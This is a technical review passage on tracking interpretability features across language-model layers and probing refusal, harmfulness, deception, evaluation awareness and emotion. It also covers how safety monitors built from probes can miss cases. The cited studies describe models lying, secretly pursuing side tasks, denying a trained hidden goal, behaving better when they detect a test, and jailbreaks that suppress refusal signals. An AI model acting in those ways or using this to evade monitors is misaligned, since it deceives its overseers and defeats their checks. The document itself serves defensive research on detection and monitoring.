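The literature search found no benchmark that compares a tracker with simple matching between layers. In one of the cell-tracking competition's rankings, every method receives the same prepared detections, so scores differ only because of how the methods link them. A benchmark for layers could do the same by giving every method the same SAEs and similarity scores. The baselines would be nearest-neighbor matching by cosine similarity, optimal assignment, and the context-based matching of Cao and colleagues.

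The benchmark could have three parts.

| Part | What is known | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Planted features that persist, turn, split and end over 26 artificial layers | The true tracks | HOTA, and CHOTA for splits |
| SAEs with different seeds and widths, all from one real layer, presented as if they were successive layers | The model does not change | Number of false births, deaths and splits |
| Neighboring layers of a language model | Nothing | Ablation pass rate, with controls |

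To avoid favoring one tracker, different people should design the planted features and tune the tracker, and some features should break the tracker's assumptions, for instance by changing direction suddenly. Each team should set its thresholds on a few layers and then freeze them. It should also test its tracker with one component switched off at a time, because an improvement might come entirely from the correction for shared drift, which simple matching could also use.

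Pass rates are comparable only if the methods report similar numbers of links. For example, a tracker that reports 5,000 links with an 80% pass rate has found 4,000 good ones, while a baseline that reports 10,000 with a 60% pass rate has found 6,000. The benchmark should therefore rank each method's links by confidence and compare pass rates for the same number of links.

The methods will probably agree on most links, so it is more efficient to test the ones where they disagree than a random sample. Suppose a tracker and a baseline disagree on 10% of latents, and on those the tracker's choice passes 50% of the time and the baseline's 30%. The overall difference is only 2 percentage points, and detecting it from separate random samples would take more than 9,000 links per method. Testing both choices for 200 of the disputed latents would be enough. At the 1.08 seconds per pair that Li measured,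 those 400 tests would take about seven minutes, though they would take longer on a large language model.

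## Following refusal, deception and other safety-relevant concepts

Most evidence on how safety-relevant concepts change with depth comes from probes, small classifiers that score each input from a model's activations. Researchers usually rate a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a lower value means the probe ranks the examples backward. Probes trained separately at each layer show where a concept is readable, but not whether probes at adjacent layers read the same feature.

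### Refusal and harmfulness

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes how later work complicated this result. One group found cones of directions that can each affect refusal. Another separated refusal from the model's judgment that a request is harmful.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, prompts cluster by whether the request is harmful, while at the last token of the whole prompt, which follows a few fixed formatting tokens, they cluster by whether the model refuses.

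Zhao and colleagues then added each direction to the activations on harmless requests and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In a later online discussion, they accepted that the refusal direction may mostly produce the words of a refusal rather than a deeper decision to decline.

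Harmfulness and refusal therefore seem to be separate features, most visible at different tokens. A tracker that follows only the last token could miss harmfulness or record it as starting later than it does. It would do better to follow both tokens and treat refusal as a new feature that may depend on harmfulness.

In GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the harmfulness direction separates harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations and has a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal direction, according to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026). A tracker that compares directions is therefore unlikely to confuse the two features, but a tracker that compares activation patterns could easily confuse them because they usually occur together.

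Refusal may also have several parts, such as the early and late components in Gemma-2-9B-IT described earlier. At layer 31, the late component also starts to affect the kind of refusal that the early one controls, although the confidence interval barely excludes zero. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* suggests that this layer encodes the wording of refusals more than the type of request. In tracking terms, this would be a late birth followed by a possible merge.

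Different kinds of refusal are hard to separate by their latents. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven categories and finds that any two share 76–96% of their top latents at layer 9. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) finds that refusals of harmful requests have similar representations across tasks, while refusals of harmless requests lie among the prompts that the model answers. A track labeled using harmful prompts may therefore miss mistaken refusals. The same study finds that the separation between harmful and harmless prompts peaks twice, at layers 11 and 17, much like the multiple concept allocation zones that Henry found for other concepts.

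### Deception

*Caught in the Act* (2025) trained probes on arguments that six models from the Qwen 2.5 family wrote for true and false answers. The probes performed near chance in early layers, best in the middle and slightly worse toward the end. The study also trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated this until no probe could tell the two kinds of argument apart. This required removing from 20 to nearly 100 directions, depending on the model.

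A tracker for deception must therefore handle a late birth and many simultaneous directions. The count includes every direction along which the two groups of arguments differ, and some of those could concern style or topic rather than deception.

The best depth to probe also depends on the kind of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes at two depths of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe.

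| Kind of lie | 20% of depth | 66% of depth |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a false claim about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Giving a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Reversing the deeper probe's scores would turn its 0.31 into 0.69, so the signal is still present after the drop from 0.64, but with the opposite sign. In the last row, reversal would give 0.86 and 0.87. The probe has probably learned something that accompanies lying in its training data and honesty in this test. A tracker that took its "deception" label from this probe could follow the wrong feature perfectly from layer to layer.

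Choosing better training examples may matter more than choosing a layer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes with different settings. The pair of honest and deceptive instructions used in training explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7%. However, the study used only layers 20, 25 and 31, so the layer might matter more over a wider range.

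### Evaluation awareness

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better when tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for this distinction in six open models. They computed a direction at each layer from 16 pairs of prompts, one mentioning a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the direction separated real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark.

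Every model's best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, but several layers were below chance, especially in the Olmo models. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, the AUROC at the last token was about 0.8 in the earliest layers and near chance in later layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all tokens, the middle layers separated the two groups again. A tracker that read only the last token would have ended this track, even though other tokens still carried the information.

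The probe's score correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned being tested, at below 0.19 across all models and layers. This may be another case where recognizing something does not reliably lead a model to act on it. The direction can still affect behavior, since three of the four models that Heidari and colleagues steered along it mentioned evaluation more often.

Probes for evaluation awareness may also be mislabelled, because benchmark questions and chats differ in format and a probe may detect only that difference. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508 when format no longer revealed the answer. Across the 35 models they probed, the best layer was at a median of 46% of the depth, but if the probes detected format, this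 result would be of little use to a developer trying to locate awareness.

Evaluation awareness that the model doesn't put into words is even harder to detect. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 over four benchmarks. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the two groups' means are about 0.6 standard deviations apart, compared with five for harmfulness in GPT-OSS. Four contrast directions did worse, with medians of 0.45–0.56. With a detector this weak, failing to detect the concept at a few layers is little evidence that it has disappeared.

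### Emotion concepts

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then computed the cosine between every pair of vectors at 14 evenly spaced layers and compared the tables of cosines across layers. The tables were similar over much of the model's depth, particularly from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

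This stability is compatible with the large drift in single directions described earlier. If a rotation $Q$ turns every vector in the same way, then

$$(Q\mathbf{a})^\top(Q\mathbf{b}) = \mathbf{a}^\top\mathbf{b}$$

and all the cosines within a layer stay the same. A tracker could use this to avoid predicting drift. To find "afraid" at a later layer, it would compare each candidate's list of cosines with the other 170 emotions, instead of comparing the directions themselves.

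*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis at all 46 layers of Gemma 2 27B. The table compares each range of layers with layer 31. Neighbor overlap is how many of an emotion's ten nearest neighbors are the same as at layer 31.

| Layers | Similarity of the cosine tables | Neighbor overlap, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.887 | 6.9 |
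| 12–21 | 0.898 | 7.1 |
| 22–26 | 0.978 | 8.8 |
| 27–34 | 0.999 | 9.8 |
| 35–40 | 0.998 | 9.6 |
| 41–45 | 0.949 | 8.5 |

Much of the early similarity comes from the words themselves. Vectors that Hollowell built from Gemma's input embeddings, before any layer had run, already scored 0.882. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) also detected 27 emotions in text with an AUROC of 0.79–0.82 by averaging fixed word vectors. The stability may not extend beyond text. In three models that process both text and images, *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) found relations that were stable for stories but changed between blocks of layers for images.

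What the vectors represent can also change across layers while their relations to one another stay stable. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude two prompts that differed only in how much Tylenol the user had taken, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. Early layers showed no clear difference in emotion, but in late layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the dangerous dose. The vectors mostly reflect the emotional tone of the current words in early layers and the emotion relevant to the coming text in late layers. A tracker that relied on the cosine tables would join the early and late vectors into one high-confidence track, and a feature that concerns the reply might then be given a label such as "the user is afraid".

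### A constructed walk-through

In this invented example, a developer wants to follow harmfulness through a 26-layer chat model that has an SAE with 16,384 latents at every layer. The test set has 500 harmful prompts, of which the model refuses 400, and 500 harmless ones, of which it refuses 50. For each prompt, the tracker records each latent's highest activation on any token, so that it doesn't lose a feature that moves between tokens.

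1. Detect. The developer looks for latents that are active on at least half of the harmful prompts and at most 5% of the harmless ones. There are none in layers 0–7 and one at layer 8, which opens a tentative track.
2. Predict. The tracker rotates the latent's direction with the map that features share between layers 8 and 9. This raises its cosine with the best candidate at layer 9 from 0.85 to 0.93.
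3. Score. As in the earlier example, a match above 0.9 adds 4.09, a match of 0.7–0.9 adds 1.61, and a miss subtracts 1.56. The tracker confirms the track at 4.55.
4. Associate. At layer 13, a track for violence competes for the same latents.

| Layer | Best match | Change in score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | First detection | | 0 |
| 9 | 0.93 | +4.09 | 4.09 |
| 10 | None above 0.7 | −1.56 | 2.53 |
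| 11 | 0.84 | +0.92 | 3.45 |
| 12 | 0.92 | +4.09 | 7.54 (confirmed) |
| 13 | 0.88 | +1.61 | 9.15 |
| 14 | 0.94 | +4.09 | 13.24 |
| 15 | 0.93 | +4.09 | 17.33 |

The match at layer 11 adds only 0.92 because the gate widens after a miss, which doubles the rate of chance matches in this example.

At layer 13, the harmfulness track scores 0.91 with candidate 1 and 0.88 with candidate 2. The violence track scores 0.90 and 0.72. Assigning candidate 2 to harmfulness and candidate 1 to violence gives a total of 1.78, against 1.63 for the reverse. With the earlier divisor of 0.1, the first assignment has a probability of 0.82. The tracker then compares layer 12 directly with layer 14, which adds 1.45 to the first assignment and 1.22 to the second. This raises the probability of the first to 0.98.

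At layer 16, two latents match the old one. The first is active on 480 of the 500 harmful prompts and has an activation similarity of 0.98 to the old latent. The second is active on all 450 refused prompts, and its similarity is

$$\frac{400}{\sqrt{500 \times 450}} \approx 0.84$$

Both latents pass a gate of 0.7, so this looks like a split. The developer trains more SAEs with different seeds. Nine out of ten at layer 16 have both latents, compared with one out of ten at layer 15, and a wider SAE at layer 15 has no refusal latent either. Removing the old latent lowers the refusal latent's activation by 70%. The model therefore probably computes refusal at layer 16, partly from harmfulness. The tracker continues the harmfulness track with the first latent and starts a refusal track, with the harmfulness track linked as its parent.

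The harmfulness track has close matches up to layer 20, then misses at layers 21 to 23. The refusal track continues to layer 25. Suppose an ordinary link has a 0.97 probability of being correct, the link across the gap at layer 10 has 0.90, and the one at the split has 0.95. Multiplying these probabilities gives the following report.

| Finding | Probability |
|---|---|
| Harmfulness is present at layer 20 | Over 0.99 |
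| The latent at layer 20 is the same feature as the one at layer 12 | 0.78 |
| The latent at layer 20 is the same feature as the one at layer 8 | 0.66 |
| Harmfulness is still present at layer 23 | 0.11 |
| The latent at layer 25 is the same feature as the refusal latent at layer 16 | 0.76 |
| Refusal at layer 16 is a new feature that depends on harmfulness | Likely, but not calibrated |

The 0.11 assumes that the misses at layers 21–23 are independent, so the developer should check layer 23 with a probe.

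### Simpler choices

The simplest alternative is to train a probe at every layer and keep the best one. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) computed a direction from each of six datasets at each of 80 layers, 480 directions in total, and kept the best layer for each dataset. This takes little compute, but the layer chosen depends on the test. In the Mistral results above, a developer who tested only on false claims about the model itself would choose the deeper layer, where the probe's output is reversed for wrong answers in harmful contexts.

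Another option is to combine layers. The gains vary a lot:

- For detecting false statements that a model has made up, averaging several good layers beat the best single layer by 0.0004–0.0086 AUROC in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), while *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) reports gains of 1.8–4.8 percentage points.
- For predicting whether a model needs to call a tool, a probe on all 81 layers of Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.936, compared with 0.912 for the middle layer and 0.908 for the last (*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026)). The table of results doesn't include the best single layer.
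- For safety classification, *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that a linear probe on all layers did about as well as one at 80% of the depth. With small neural networks as probes, using all layers could be worse.

The largest test concerns deception. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and used them to detect agents that were secretly pursuing a side task. After each step, they added a question such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They filled in a false answer and a true one, and compared the scores. Their simplest probe averages this difference over six layers:

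$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{\ell}\left[\sigma\left(s_\ell(\text{false answer})\right) - \sigma\left(s_\ell(\text{true answer})\right)\right]$$

where $s_\ell$ is the output of the linear probe at layer $\ell$ and $\sigma$ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. A second version replaces each linear probe with a small neural network. Two others read all six layers together. One joins the layers' activations and summarizes how they vary across tokens, and the other is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers.

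On most of the larger models, all four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, where the joint probes scored 0.98, the small networks 0.94 and the linear probes 0.89. The small networks and linear probes read the same layers and the same token, so the difference between them comes from the small networks' greater flexibility. The joint probes combine layers but also read more tokens, so we can't attribute the remaining 0.04 to combining layers.

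A developer with plenty of labeled examples should therefore start with probes, which need no matching between layers. A joint probe can also learn which layers to use.

### What a track adds to a monitor

A track is more useful when labels are scarce or when a developer wants to know why a probe fails. If a probe works at layer 12 and fails at layer 20, a track can help show whether the feature ended, changed direction or split. It can also show which layers have probes that detect the same feature. Suppose a monitor averages six probes, three that have learned harmfulness and three that have learned refusal. On a harmful request that the model answers, the harmfulness probes might score 0.9 and the refusal probes 0.1. The average is only 0.5, although the harmfulness probes alone would have flagged the request. A joint probe could avoid this only if its training data included such cases.

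A false track can do harm because ordinary tests may not reveal it. Suppose the tracker in the constructed example had followed the refusal latent after layer 16 and kept the label "harmfulness". On typical test data, the model might refuse 495 of 500 harmful requests. The refusal latent would detect those 495, or 99%, while the correct latent would detect 96%. The refusal latent would score higher, but it would miss all five harmful requests that the model answered, which are the ones the monitor is meant to catch.

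The distinction matters in real models too. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts lower a model's refusal signal while its harmfulness signal often stays high. A classifier based on Qwen2's harmfulness signal correctly judged 75% of one group of these prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, correctly judged 17.8%.

Whether a doubtful track is worse than none depends on what the monitor replaces. Let $p$ be the probability that the track is right, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the shares of dangerous cases that the monitor catches when the track is right and wrong. If the developer drops another safeguard that catches a share $b$, the change helps on average only if

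$$p > \frac{b - m_0}{m_1 - m_0}$$

With $b = 0.60$, $m_1 = 0.90$ and $m_0 = 0.05$, the track's probability of being correct must be above 0.65. The label from layer 8 barely passes at 0.66, and the one from layer 12 passes at 0.78. But the average understates the risk, because if the track is wrong, the monitor fails on nearly every case at once. Adding the monitor while keeping the old safeguard is safer, provided that reviewers don't treat the absence of an alert as evidence of safety.

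The value of $m_1$ may also be lower than a good AUROC suggests. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. When set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, but when set to flag 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If $m_1$ were 0.568, the monitor in the example could never justify dropping a safeguard that catches 60%, no matter how reliable the track was.

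Even a probe that reads a concept correctly can stop firing in a new context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers and to deny doing so. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to those customers but flagged only 2% of the denials to free users, with a false-alarm rate of 2% for both groups. They suggest that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it talks to free users. Whether or not that is the reason, the probe would rarely flag those conversations, and a developer who monitored only them would learn nothing about how the model behaves with business customers.

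A monitor based on a track should therefore be able to report "no reading" as well as "safe" and "unsafe". In the example, it would give no reading for harmfulness from layer 21 onward. The developer can also check the monitor regularly with a few harmful prompts that the model is known to answer. If the right latent catches 90% of these and the wrong one 5%, a test that requires at least three catches in five prompts would pass the right latent 99% of the time and the wrong one about 0.1%. Five prompts are too few to train a probe but enough to detect this identity switch.
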